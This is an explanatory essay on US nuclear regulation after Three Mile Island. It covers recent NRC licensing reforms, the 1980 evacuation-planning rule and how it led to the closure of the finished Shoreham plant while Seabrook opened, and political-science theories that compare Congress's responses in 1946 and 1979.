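The accident may still have had an effect even though the cancellation rate stayed steady. Fewer orders remained by 1979, so ten cancellations a year removed a larger share of them, and some of the plants that utilities abandoned in the 1980s were nearly complete. A poll just before the accident found 53 percent in favour of building more plants and 29 percent against. Afterwards a majority opposed building more for the first time, and in 1985 about 60 percent still did, though most people wanted to keep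 using nuclear power.

The accident probably kept some of those unfinished plants from opening, and it might have delayed new orders when demand recovered. But it cannot explain the collapse in orders between 1973 and 1978, which happened before the accident.

### The push for faster licensing

Congress revisited the NRC's powers in the ADVANCE Act, which President Joe Biden signed in July 2024. The act cut fees for companies developing advanced reactors and set a 25-month timetable for some applications at existing nuclear sites. The NRC still had to protect the public, but the act also ordered it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

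President Donald Trump went much further in May 2025 with four executive orders on nuclear power. In one of them, Executive Order 14300, he told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits and carry out a "wholesale revision" of its rules. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners. The dismissal weakened the protection against presidential pressure that a five-member commission was supposed to give.

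The agency proposed many of the changes in 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page proposal published that summer, and *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* (Goldberg, 2026) reported another in September that also covered reactor oversight.

In October the NRC finished what it called the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. Companies can now support a commercial licence application with tests and analysis from demonstration reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has authorised. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that supporters such as the Heritage Foundation called the usual process slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that the NRC would rely on other agencies' judgements,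 some of them based on classified data that outsiders could not check. The NRC replied that it would still review every design independently, and it added wording that says applicants must meet the same safety standards.

A rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for licensing hearings. The most complex cases, including most new reactors, usually get an 18-month schedule, and simpler cases get a shorter one. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC dropped two proposals that would have made it harder for opponents to take part, one of which would have limited representation by non-lawyers.

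Two weeks later the agency narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, its panel of outside experts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the panel would no longer review licence renewals automatically. It would also lose its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The Kemeny Commission had wanted to give the panel more influence. The NRC scheduled the change for 1 February 2027 unless it received significant objections by 17 December. It expects to save at most about $390,000 a year.

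The case for faster licensing is strongest where the NRC has already approved a design or where a plant has run well for decades. Delay is expensive, as utilities found in the 1980s. A rule written for a large water-cooled reactor may also make little sense for a small one that uses a different coolant.

But the good safety record since the 1980s comes from reactors that companies and inspectors now know well. A new design has no such record, so the NRC has to judge it mostly from calculations and tests, on a fixed schedule and with fewer people. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows.

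## How did new evacuation rules help close the finished Shoreham plant?

Most of the changes after Three Mile Island concerned the plants themselves, but the NRC's emergency planning rule of August 1980 made a reactor's licence depend on whether people nearby could take shelter or leave in time. Utilities needed state and local governments to organise most of that. On Long Island, New York, a county and a governor who opposed the Shoreham reactor refused to take part. In 1989 the owner agreed to give up a finished plant that had cost about $5.5 billion and had never sold any electricity.

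### The rule of August 1980

Before the accident, regulators mostly assumed that good engineering would make evacuation plans unnecessary. Licensing required off-site planning only within about three miles of a plant, according to Hastie. A new federal rule, 10 CFR 50.47, created two much larger emergency planning zones around each big reactor. Within about 10 miles, utilities and governments had to prepare to protect people from the plume, the radioactive gas and dust that might drift from the plant. Within about 50 miles, they had to prepare to keep people from consuming contaminated food, milk and water.

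A circle with a 10-mile radius covers about 314 square miles, 11 times the area of one with a three-mile radius. Local planners could adjust the boundary to fit roads, hills and town lines.

The distances came from a report that staff of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency published in December 1978, three months before the accident. They compared the doses that various accidents might cause with the projected dose at which officials should act to protect people, 1 to 5 rem. In the accidents that plants had to be able to withstand, and in most core melts, doses beyond 10 miles would stay below that level. In the worst melts, doses could exceed it farther out, but doses high enough to kill people quickly would occur mostly within 10 miles. The staff also reasoned that police and bus companies prepared for 10 miles could work farther out if they had to.

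So people living 11 miles away were not necessarily safe. During the Fukushima accident in 2011, the NRC's chairman advised Americans in Japan to stay 50 miles from the reactors. *Briefing Paper on Emergency Preparedness at U.S. Nuclear Reactors*, published by the antinuclear campaign group NIRS, argues that the 10-mile zone is therefore too small, and counts roughly 120 million Americans living within 50 miles of a plant. The chairman had poor information about the damage and was being cautious, but his advice suggests that American officials would not feel bound by the 10-mile line in a severe accident.

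### Sirens, drills and two federal agencies

An emergency plan had to meet 16 standards. Most dealt with organisation: who was in charge, how the utility would classify an accident and notify local officials, which hospitals would treat contaminated patients, and how emergency workers would limit their radiation doses. Residents had to receive regular information on what to do. Planners also had to prepare a range of protective actions, since staying indoors can be safer than driving through a radioactive plume.

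Officials had to be able to alert everyone in the 10-mile zone within about 15 minutes of hearing from the utility, which in practice usually meant sirens. Industry groups called the 15-minute limit arbitrary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that the limit's technical basis was open to dispute, that the equipment might be expensive and that nobody might ever need it. But it argued that alerting people street by street would take hours, and that some accidents might not leave that much time.

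Each plant had to hold an exercise with local governments every year. A state with several plants could rotate among them, as long as it joined an exercise at each one at least once every three years. A new plant needed a full-scale exercise in the year before it got its first full-power licence.

FEMA judged whether the state and local plans were adequate and whether officials could carry them out. The NRC judged the utility's plan, then decided whether the whole arrangement gave "reasonable assurance" of protection. In a licensing hearing, FEMA's finding stood unless someone rebutted it with evidence.

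The NRC had considered shutting plants automatically if their state or local emergency plans lacked federal approval, but it chose a milder rule for reactors already running. If it found serious deficiencies, the utility had four months to correct them before the NRC had to decide whether to close the plant. A new reactor had no grace period, because it could not run at full power without a favourable finding.

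### How counties gained leverage

The Atomic Energy Act gave states no say over reactor safety. In April 1983, in a case from California, the Supreme Court confirmed that only the federal government could regulate the radiation hazards of building and running reactors. States could still refuse new plants for economic reasons, and they set the prices that most utilities charged.

The emergency planning rule left this division of powers formally unchanged, but it required the NRC to make a finding about things it did not control, such as whether county police would direct traffic and whether schools would bus children away. A court could have struck down a county's own radiation limits for a reactor. But if a county declined to write a plan, there was no local law to strike down, and no federal agency could order the county's police to practise an evacuation.

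Utilities saw the danger while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was still writing the rule, and some commenters said it would give state and local governments a veto. The NRC answered that local officials could already restrict a plant through zoning, environmental laws and electricity prices. It admitted that those decisions usually came once, when a utility chose a site, while emergency planning needed continuing cooperation. It expected state and local officials to act "as partners in this undertaking".

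The timing strengthened the local governments' position. The NRC made its finding when a utility applied for an operating licence, after the company had borrowed the money and built the plant. A county that refused to cooperate at that stage could impose far larger losses than one that had objected to the site.

In 1980, Congress had allowed for a refusal by letting the NRC accept a utility's own plan. But the NRC wrote only a vague exception into its rule. A utility that missed some of the 16 standards could argue that the gaps were not significant, that it had compensated for them in other ways, or that there were compelling reasons to run the plant anyway. Nobody knew what a plan without any government help would have to contain.

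### Long Island and the price of Shoreham

Long Island runs about 120 miles east from New York City, and its bridges and tunnels to the mainland are all at the western end. Shoreham is on the north shore, 55 miles from the city. Many people living east of the plant would have had to drive past it to leave the island by road.

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the Shoreham plant in April 1966. It expected to spend $65 million on a 540-megawatt reactor and open it in 1973. It then enlarged the design to 820 megawatts, which raised the estimate to $217 million and delayed the opening to 1975. By 1979 the price had reached $1.5 billion, according to Molloy University's *L.I. How Did We Get Here?*. That was 23 times the first estimate, and the NRC had not yet written its evacuation rule.

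Shoreham's price kept rising. The American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* describes design changes that were slow and expensive to install. In 1983 the crankshaft broke in one of the plant's emergency diesel generators, which supply electricity to the safety equipment if outside power fails. Other plants that had bought generators of the same make found the same weakness. LILCO did not declare Shoreham complete until 1985.

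### Suffolk County decides that nobody can leave

Suffolk County, which covers the eastern two-thirds of the island, at first worked with LILCO on an emergency plan. In 1982 it decided to write its own, and its consultants delivered a draft that December. After hearings, the county legislature resolved on 17 February 1983 that no local plan could protect residents in a serious accident. It rejected both the consultants' draft and the plan LILCO had sent to the state, and declared that the county would carry out neither.

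The county's experts expected that many people living well outside the 10-mile zone would also leave and clog the roads for those in greater danger. They had good evidence from Three Mile Island, where far more people left than the governor had advised to leave.

LILCO and the county were partly arguing about different things, so the county could be right that a full evacuation would fail even if LILCO's plan met the federal rule. Opponents often spoke of evacuating 1.3 million people, roughly the population of all Suffolk County, but the 10-mile zone held well under 200,000. The NRC required reasonable measures to reduce people's doses, which could include staying indoors. It did not require a utility to evacuate the island, or even to clear the zone within a fixed time.

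Mario Cuomo became governor in January 1983 and took the county's side. He refused to impose a state plan on Suffolk or to approve LILCO's plan. In Newsday's *To Long Islanders, Mario Cuomo defined opposition to Shoreham nuclear plant*, he recalls thinking about how hard it was to drive home from the beach on a summer weekend.

A group that supported the plant sued the county, arguing that federal law barred the county from obstructing a reactor on safety grounds. In 1985 a federal judge ruled against the group because the county had no federal duty to adopt an emergency plan, and an appeals court later agreed.

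### LILCO writes its own plan

LILCO drew up a plan that used its own employees in place of police and county officials. More than a thousand of them would direct traffic, block roads, tow stalled cars, sound the sirens and tell the public when to leave. Opponents argued that a private company could not lawfully do these things, and raised ten objections to LILCO's legal authority. When LILCO asked an NRC licensing board to dismiss the objections without a hearing, Suffolk County and the State of New York opposed the request in a brief of more than 100 pages.

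In February 1985 a New York trial court agreed with the governments that under the plan LILCO would use police powers it did not have. The NRC's licensing board relied on that ruling when it decided against the plan two months later. In 1988, when the plan had been in dispute for five years, New York's highest court threw out the ruling, reasoning that judges should not rule on an emergency that might never happen.

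LILCO also needed to hold an exercise, but Suffolk County refused to take part. Local officials normally did, as John Roberts, then a young White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, explained to the White House counsel in January 1986 (Roberts, 1986, *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*). The county also made it a crime to imitate its officials' roles in an exercise without permission. A federal judge blocked that law shortly before LILCO's staff held the exercise in February, with federal evaluators watching.

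The exercise did little to settle whether LILCO's plan was adequate. FEMA normally gives an overall opinion on that question, but GAO's *Unique Features of Shoreham Nuclear Plant Emergency Planning* found that FEMA gave none this time because the courts were still considering whether LILCO could legally carry out its plan. FEMA also did not require the usual public meeting afterwards. Its regional director, Frank Petrone, resigned that April in a dispute with headquarters over his conclusion that the exercise could not show that residents would be safe without government participation. An NRC licensing board later ruled that the exercise had been too limited and had exposed basic flaws in the plan. LILCO had to hold another exercise in June 1988.

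### "Best efforts" in a real emergency

In July 1986 the NRC's commissioners ruled that they had to consider LILCO's plan even though the state and county governments opposed it. They reasoned that if a serious accident happened, the governor and the county would do their best to protect people, whatever they had said beforehand, and would probably use LILCO's plan because it would be the only one they had. Lawyers called this reasoning the "realism doctrine".

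In March 1987 the NRC proposed making the doctrine a general rule. It received about 11,500 individual letters, 27,000 form letters, and petitions with about 16,300 signatures. That August the House voted 261 to 160 against an amendment that would have kept the rule from applying to Shoreham and to Seabrook in New Hampshire, the only two plants then waiting for a licence despite such a refusal. The rule took effect in December.

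Under the new rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assumed that officials would do their best in an emergency. It could presume that they would generally follow the utility's plan unless someone showed otherwise. The NRC admitted that a utility's plan would probably protect people less well than one with full government support. It would still refuse a licence if the plan was inadequate, so a state's refusal to support a plan could in some cases keep a plant closed.

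Massachusetts, New York, Suffolk County and several campaign groups challenged the rule in court. They objected to the assumption that officials who had rejected a utility's plan for years would follow it in an accident, though they did not seriously dispute that officials would try to help. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the rule in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. United States of America* (1988). The judges thought it reasonable to expect that officials in a real accident would use the only plan available. They left the governments free to challenge how the NRC applied the rule to a particular plant.

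A county could overcome the presumption by presenting a workable government plan that officials would really use, but that would have given the NRC the kind of plan it wanted. This put opponents who argued that no plan could work in a difficult position.

The NRC was surely right that police officers would not stand by during a nuclear accident, but it had a weaker case for assuming that they would respond well. Plants held annual exercises because people perform better in an emergency when they have practised, and Suffolk's police had never practised LILCO's plan. FEMA was reluctant to judge such plans because it would have to guess what the officials would do.

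On 18 November 1988, President Reagan issued an executive order offering federal help whenever state or local governments declined or failed to prepare adequate plans (Reagan Library, 1988). The order required FEMA to be ready to take over any functions needed to protect the public. An unnamed official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Acts to Curb States' Ability to Block A-Plants* said the refusals were unfairly harming the nuclear industry. Representative Markey, who had led the House campaign for a moratorium in 1979, asked for a legal opinion on whether FEMA could take command during an accident. The Congressional Research Service provided one in *Whether the Federal Emergency Management Agency May Assume "Command and Control Functions"* (1989).

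### A licence for a plant its owner had agreed to close

By late 1988 LILCO was winning its case before the NRC. FEMA had reported favourably on the plan after the second exercise. In September the licensing board expelled the state and the county from the proceedings for refusing to hand over information about their own emergency plans. The commissioners confirmed the expulsion in March 1989.

But LILCO also needed the state, because the New York Public Service Commission set its electricity prices and the company was close to bankruptcy after years of paying interest on a plant that earned nothing. At a rate of 10 percent, the interest on $4 billion would be $400 million a year.

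The state could also put pressure on LILCO through the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA). A 1986 law had created LIPA as a public body that could buy LILCO's shares or assets and close Shoreham, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study*. LILCO therefore risked a public takeover as well as bankruptcy.

In May 1988, Cuomo and LILCO agreed in principle to scrap the plant, but the deal collapsed after some Long Island legislators objected. They signed a second agreement on 28 February 1989. Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that this one needed approval from LILCO's shareholders and three state bodies, and did not list the legislature among them. LILCO would sell Shoreham to the state for $1 and never run it commercially. In return, the company could expect price increases of about 5 percent a year for roughly a decade.

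The NRC voted 4 to 0 to grant Shoreham a full-power licence on 20 April 1989, seven weeks after the agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* reported that it was the first American reactor to receive a licence on the basis of an emergency plan written by its owner. LILCO promised not to run the plant at full power before its shareholders voted on the agreement, which they approved in June.

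Opponents challenged the closure agreement in court, but New York's highest court upheld it in a decision published by Leagle. LIPA took over the plant in 1992 and finished dismantling the radioactive parts in 1994. The work cost $181.5 million, according to the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant, New York*. It would have cost much less if LILCO had not made parts of the reactor radioactive by testing it at up to 5 percent power in the mid-1980s.

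### Who paid?

LILCO sold the plant for $1, but it recovered much of its investment through higher electricity prices and took a large tax deduction for the loss. If its customers, about a million households and businesses, had split the full $5.5 billion equally, each would have owed $5,500.

Investors also lost money. State regulators ruled in 1985 that LILCO had wasted roughly $1.4 billion on Shoreham and could not charge customers for it. The company also paid its ordinary shareholders no dividends between 1984 and 1989.

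In 1998 LIPA took over most of LILCO's electricity business, along with the remaining debt from Shoreham. As a public body it could borrow more cheaply and avoid some taxes, so it cut prices by about 20 percent. Long Island Press (2011) complained that the takeover left customers with billions of dollars of liabilities and "let the shareholders and the bondholders off the hook". That criticism fits the takeover better than it fits Shoreham's whole history, given investors' earlier losses.

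Suffolk residents also paid for a tax dispute over Shoreham. The county and local school districts had collected large property taxes on the plant, and LILCO later won a ruling that they had overvalued it. The newspaper reported that residents were still paying an extra 2.5 percent on their electricity bills to cover the cost.

### Why did Seabrook open?

Public Service Company of New Hampshire built the Seabrook reactor on the coast, about two miles from Massachusetts. Six Massachusetts towns lay within the 10-mile zone. In September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, Governor Michael Dukakis announced that Massachusetts would not submit emergency plans for them. Like Long Island, the area had narrow roads and crowded summer beaches. FEMA said in 1987 that it could not approve the arrangements for people on the beaches, though it changed its position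 the next year.

The company wrote its own plan for the Massachusetts towns, and the NRC judged it under the 1987 rule. Seabrook received its full-power licence in March 1990 and began selling electricity that summer.

| | Shoreham | Seabrook |
|---|---|---|
| **Government that refused to plan** | Suffolk County and New York State | Massachusetts |
| **Area affected by the refusal** | The whole 10-mile zone | Six towns across the state line |
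| **State where the plant stood** | Opposed the plant | Supported the plant |
| **Owner's finances** | Close to bankruptcy | Bankrupt in January 1988 |
| **Full-power licence** | April 1989 | March 1990 |
| **Result** | Sold to the state and dismantled | Opened in 1990 |

New Hampshire took part in evacuation planning for its side of the border, so the utility had to replace government help in only part of the zone. The state also controlled the electricity prices of Seabrook's main owner, and its governors wanted the plant to run. It agreed to price increases of 5.5 percent a year for seven years to get the company out of bankruptcy. Customers in New York faced years of similar increases without getting a working reactor.

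### What closed Shoreham?

The evacuation issue gave opponents their strongest argument and delayed the licence, but it did not legally stop the plant. Richard Kessel, LIPA's first chairman, told Long Island Press that Shoreham would have operated commercially if the state had not made its deal with LILCO. Kessel had helped lead the campaign against the plant, so he had no obvious reason to play down the evacuation issue. The NRC's unanimous vote supports his claim, though further lawsuits could have delayed the opening.

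The delay of more than six years between the county's resolution and the licence still mattered a great deal. Repairing the diesel generators and finishing the plant would have taken some of that time anyway. But after 1985, LILCO had a completed reactor it could not use, and interest accumulated during the legal dispute.

Cost explains why LILCO accepted the settlement, but not why Shoreham closed while Seabrook opened. Seabrook was about as expensive, and its main owner went bankrupt. A high construction cost is not by itself a reason to abandon a finished plant, because closing it does not recover the money. LILCO gave up Shoreham because the state offered to help it recover its losses in return, and could otherwise have refused to let it raise its prices.

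Chernobyl cannot explain the difference either. Westfair Online says the disaster galvanised opposition to Shoreham, and it probably made a compromise harder. But Suffolk had rejected evacuation planning three years before Chernobyl, and the disaster also turned Dukakis against Seabrook, which opened anyway.

LILCO made its own position worse. After a hurricane in September 1985, parts of eastern Long Island had no electricity for up to two weeks, and customers blamed the company. It also faced a racketeering lawsuit that accused it of lying to get higher prices for Shoreham. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported that LILCO settled the case for $400 million in refunds and price reductions two weeks before the 1989 agreement. By then, few politicians on Long Island had anything to gain from defending the company.

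State politics probably made the largest difference. Cuomo supported the county that refused to take part in emergency planning for Shoreham, but he had acted differently at another plant. When Rockland County withdrew from emergency planning for the Indian Point reactors, his administration supplied state workers to fill the gap in 1983, and the NRC let the reactors keep running. Indian Point was about 35 miles north of midtown Manhattan and had more people within 10 miles than Shoreham did, though its reactors were already producing electricity and a state agency owned one of them.

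The evacuation rule let New York oppose Shoreham on safety grounds without regulating reactor safety, which federal law barred states from doing. The state then used its ordinary power over electricity prices to reach a settlement. Either one alone might not have closed the plant. Without the dispute over evacuation, LILCO would probably have started the reactor in the mid-1980s and been in a much stronger position to demand higher prices. LILCO could also have waited for the licence and opened the plant if the state had not controlled prices.

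### Smaller zones for smaller reactors

The NRC later tried to move some of these disputes to an earlier stage, when a utility had less to lose. Under rules from 1989, a company can apply for approval of a site before it builds anything. The NRC told Congress that the applicant must first identify any physical features that could seriously obstruct emergency plans. On Long Island, this requirement would have raised the question of the roads before LILCO had spent billions. The 1987 rule also survives, and the NRC lists it as the "Realism Rule" in its *Regulations, Guidance, and Generic Communications*.

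The zones have changed mainly for smaller reactors. The 1980 rule already let the NRC set smaller zones case by case for reactors producing less than 250 megawatts of heat and for gas-cooled designs. Small reactors contain less radioactive material, and some would take longer to release it. In 1997, NRC staff examined whether newer large designs should also have simpler emergency planning (NRC 1997), but the agency kept the 10-mile zone for them.

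A November 2023 rule lets developers of small modular reactors and other new designs calculate an emergency planning zone for each plant. Federal Register's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) counts water-cooled reactors above 1,000 megawatts of heat as large, and Shoreham would have produced more than twice that. Under the new method, the zone covers the area where people could receive more than 1 rem of radiation over four days and would need protective action planned in advance. The developer must also consider hazards from neighbouring facilities and show in drills that its staff can respond.

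If the calculated zone ends at the plant's fence, the NRC does not require an off-site evacuation plan for a licence, so a county cannot block the licence by refusing to help with one. Supporters consider it wasteful to make people plan for doses that a small reactor could not produce. But if the developer's calculation underestimates a possible release, the people outside the fence may have no sirens and no practised plan.

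## Why did the bomb produce a new institution and the accident mainly amendments?

Congress created a new agency in 1946 mainly because it had no existing one to amend. Both the May-Johnson and McMahon bills proposed a commission, and the scientists' campaign affected who would run it. By 1979 the NRC already licensed reactors, so legislators who were angry with it could adjust its powers without deciding again who should own or run nuclear power.

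The two situations also differed in other ways, most of which made a new institution easier to create in 1946 than in 1979.

| | After Hiroshima | After Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing agency** | Only an Army project under war powers | The NRC, with power to license, inspect and fine |
| **Owner of the technology** | Federal government | Mostly private utilities with federal licences |
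| **Established interests** | Few: the Army, its contractors, some inventors and mining firms | Utilities, manufacturers, lenders, customers and organised opponents |
| **Committee in charge** | Disputed, until the Senate created a special committee | Three main committees in the House and two in the Senate |
| **Source of expertise** | Scientists from the wartime project | NRC staff, industry engineers, a presidential commission and outside critics |
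| **Visible harm** | A destroyed city in an enemy country | Frightened families, but no visible injuries and very little radiation |
| **Foreign rivalry** | Fear that the Soviet Union would build a bomb | Little direct rivalry, but worry about imported oil |

Congress could make a fresh start more easily in 1946, when the government already owned the plants, than in 1979. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* counts 71 working power reactors in 1981, and nuclear plants produced nearly 11 percent of the country's electricity by 1982. If Congress had tried to take over or close those plants, it would have faced a fight over compensation and had to find another source of electricity for their customers.

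Expertise had also spread by 1979. When most of the project's scientists turned against the May-Johnson bill, the Army had few other people who could explain the bomb to Congress. By the time of the accident, both sides had their own experts, and opponents of nuclear power had found some of theirs inside the AEC. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* recounts that citizen groups at first lacked respectable technical evidence that a reactor might release lethal amounts of radioactivity, so at licensing hearings they argued about the small amounts that reactors release in normal operation. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at the AEC's Livermore laboratory, had been warning about those releases since 1969, and the AEC made concessions in 1971.

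Even after the accident, these critics had not persuaded most of the people in charge. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak* reports a survey from the early 1980s in which regulators, congressional leaders and technical experts still favoured nuclear power.

### Why some disasters lead to new laws

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured attention by news coverage and congressional testimony, and also looked at what the witnesses discussed and which side they took.

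Most such events change the main subject of debate in their field, according to *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998). They can also bring new groups into politics, and groups often try to widen the issue or contain it. The results depend partly on who was already active. After an industrial accident, many people will defend the industry, whereas an earthquake has no comparable group of defenders.

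Birkland contrasted Three Mile Island with the 1989 spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* along the Alaskan coast. Anger at the spill's damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. Birkland concluded that Three Mile Island had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and people had already taken sides on nuclear power. Congress acted at a similar speed in both cases, since the oil spill law took about 17 months, two months longer than the NRC's authorization act of 1980.

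His explanation fits the accident well, because both sides could treat it as proof that they had been right. Opponents pointed to a wrecked reactor and confused officials, while supporters pointed out that the containment had held and hardly any radiation had reached the public.

Birkland's framework is harder to apply to Hiroshima. The American government caused the destruction on purpose, and the bombing revealed a new weapon, not a failure of regulation. The harm fell on a wartime enemy, so American legislators worried mainly about what another country might later do to their own cities. Birkland's measures wouldn't work well either, because secrecy had kept atomic energy out of the newspapers and public hearings before August 1945, and any increase in coverage or hearings would look enormous.

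The lack of established groups helps explain why the politics of 1945 was so fluid. The scientists formed their national federation about three months after the bombing, and Truman changed sides within four months of recommending the Army's bill. By 1979, most of the people who testified about nuclear power had been arguing about it for years.

### Who had a proposal ready?

John Kingdon offered a different explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He conducted 247 interviews in Washington in the late 1970s, mostly with people who worked on health and transport policy, and wrote 23 case studies. He described three largely separate "streams": problems that attract attention, proposals that specialists have been developing, and political conditions such as the public mood or a new administration. Major change becomes possible when the three briefly come together, in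 what he called a "policy window". A "policy entrepreneur", someone who has been waiting with a proposal, can then present it as a solution to the problem.

The War Department had a bill ready within weeks of the Japanese surrender in 1945, which by Kingdon's logic should have given it a great advantage. The bill failed, partly because McMahon obtained his own committee and used it to develop a rival bill. A policy entrepreneur who controlled a committee could therefore overcome an opponent's head start.

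*Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, by Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, proposes that committee chairmen can use hearings without a bill to claim a new subject or push a rival committee into acting. Strict rules decide which committee may handle a bill, but chairmen have more freedom to hold hearings when they have no bill to consider. McMahon held almost a month of such hearings before he introduced his bill. The Senate had already assigned him the subject, so he used them more to build support than to win jurisdiction.

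In 1979 the proposals were less ready. Members of Congress could vote on a six-month moratorium almost immediately, but the plan to replace the NRC's commissioners with a single administrator came from the Kemeny Commission seven months after the accident. Few legislators had committed to it, and some of the most important disliked it. President Carter could strengthen the chairman through a faster procedure, so supporters of a single administrator never advanced a bill.

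Foreign events also drew attention to a competing problem, energy supply. Kingdon used energy as an example of how interest in a problem comes and goes. Interest rose after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, faded, and returned in the spring of 1979, when the Iranian revolution reduced oil supplies and drivers queued for petrol. The Senate rejected the moratorium on 17 July, two days after Carter gave a televised speech on the energy crisis. The petrol queues made it harder that summer to argue that the country could do without new reactors, though the vote doesn't prove that they caused the moratorium to fail.

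Policy windows are much easier to identify afterwards. One can explain Congress's decision to keep the NRC's commission by saying that the window was closing, but if Congress had abolished the commission, one could have said that Kemeny had found an open window. Kingdon left room for chance, which makes his account realistic but hard to disprove.

### How nuclear power lost its protectors before the accident

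Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who studied a longer period, described a "policy monopoly" as an arrangement in which a small group of officials, legislators and companies controls a subject and most other people do not get involved. It depends on a favourable "policy image", the way people commonly understand the subject, and on a friendly "venue", such as a committee or agency with authority over the subject. If the image worsens, other committees, courts and state governments take an interest and may spread further criticism.

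*The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991) outlines the book in which Baumgartner and Jones tested this idea on eight subjects, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety. They collected data from an index of popular magazines, the *New York Times*, records of congressional hearings, a directory of associations, stock prices and regulatory statistics. They also checked figures on the underlying problems to see whether attention simply followed those problems. They analyzed the data mainly by plotting these measures over several decades.

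*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) counts magazine articles on nuclear power and classifies them by tone. Critical articles overtook favourable ones around the end of the 1960s, about a decade before Three Mile Island. The subject of debate changed too. The Department of Energy's *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* describes an argument in the 1950s over the government's role in encouraging nuclear power, and one in the 1970s over breeder reactors, safety and waste.

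Public opinion moved more slowly. *Three Mile Island* reports a 1960 telephone survey in which 64 percent approved of using atomic power to make electricity and 6 percent disapproved. Opposition had grown a good deal by early 1979, but opponents outnumbered supporters only after the accident.

The changes in Congress follow the pattern more closely. *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress* (Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert, 1993) traced several subjects through committee hearings and found that particular committees had strong biases. A change in jurisdiction could therefore affect policy even if few legislators changed their minds. For nuclear power, Congress had broken up the AEC by 1975, and it abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

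The best explanation for why the accident produced so little new structure is that Congress had already made its largest institutional changes before March 1979. The accident gave critics much better evidence, but there was no longer a protected agency and committee for them to break up.

Baumgartner and Jones also distinguish waves of enthusiasm, in which supporters build institutions for a new technology, from waves of criticism, in which opponents weaken them. Congress began to build the nuclear monopoly with the 1946 Act, though fear of the bomb mattered at least as much as enthusiasm for atomic power. Their account does less to explain why Congress preferred McMahon's commission to the Army's.

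### Were the two shocks really the cause?

The urgency in 1946 may have come from the end of the war more than from public alarm. The War Department was drafting its bill before the public knew the bomb existed, so public alarm cannot explain the first proposal. Truman called for quick action to replace the war powers and keep the plants' staff.

No legal deadline forced Congress to act that summer, however. Truman did not formally proclaim the end of hostilities until 31 December 1946, and the Army ran the plants until the AEC took over at midnight. The end of the war explains why officials wanted a statute, but not why Congress rejected the one they had prepared, which would have solved the same problem sooner. The public argument over civilian control and the dispute over committees do more to explain that rejection.

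The corresponding doubt about Three Mile Island is that the accident only sped up changes already under way. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) found that utilities waited an average of 14 months for construction permits the AEC issued before July 1971, but 40 months for permits they had applied for by then and not yet received.

In that month a federal appeals court ruled against the AEC over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The judges said the agency had to make its own assessment of each reactor's environmental effects, including those not caused by radiation. Licensing stopped for about 18 months, slightly longer than the 17 months between the Three Mile Island accident and the NRC's next full-power licence. Reviews had already begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, so the ruling was not the only cause of longer reviews. Reviews for operating licences kept lengthening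 through the 1970s and then shortened in the 1980s, the opposite of what one would expect if the accident had started the trend.

Opponents contributed to these delays even though they usually lost their arguments. Benson cites a 1979 study by Cohen, who found that officials rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections at construction permit hearings. Yet cases with objections about accident safety took about 11 months longer. Cohen thought this was mainly because the staff themselves were uncertain about safety, not because the public was obstructive.

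The longer reviews may have improved safety. In Benson's data, a reactor whose operating licence took 10 percent longer had roughly 4 percent fewer reportable safety incidents once it was running. He adjusted for the reactor's age and technical features, but warns that his methods cannot establish cause and effect.

Some of the reforms after the accident, such as resident inspectors and the 10-mile emergency zone, also had earlier origins. But the accident did more than speed up earlier plans. It led to changes in operator training, where the warning from Davis-Besse had changed nothing, and to the creation of INPO, which had no forerunner.

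### What can two cases show?

At least seven things differed between 1946 and 1979, and two cases are too few to tell how much each one mattered. The cases are also not independent, because the first response helped shape the second. Congress had a regulator and licensed owners to deal with in 1979 because of laws it had passed since 1946.

Both events are also famous partly because Congress acted afterwards. Part of the core melted in the Detroit reactor in 1966, and a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged safety systems in 1975. Neither led to a major law. Anyone who studied only Hiroshima and Three Mile Island would overestimate how often a nuclear event leads to legislation.

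Wider comparisons help with this problem. Birkland included several kinds of disaster. Baumgartner and Jones followed eight subjects over time, because any one subject may be unusual and a snapshot of many doesn't show how they change. But this research all concerns the United States, where a proposal has to get through two chambers and several committees.

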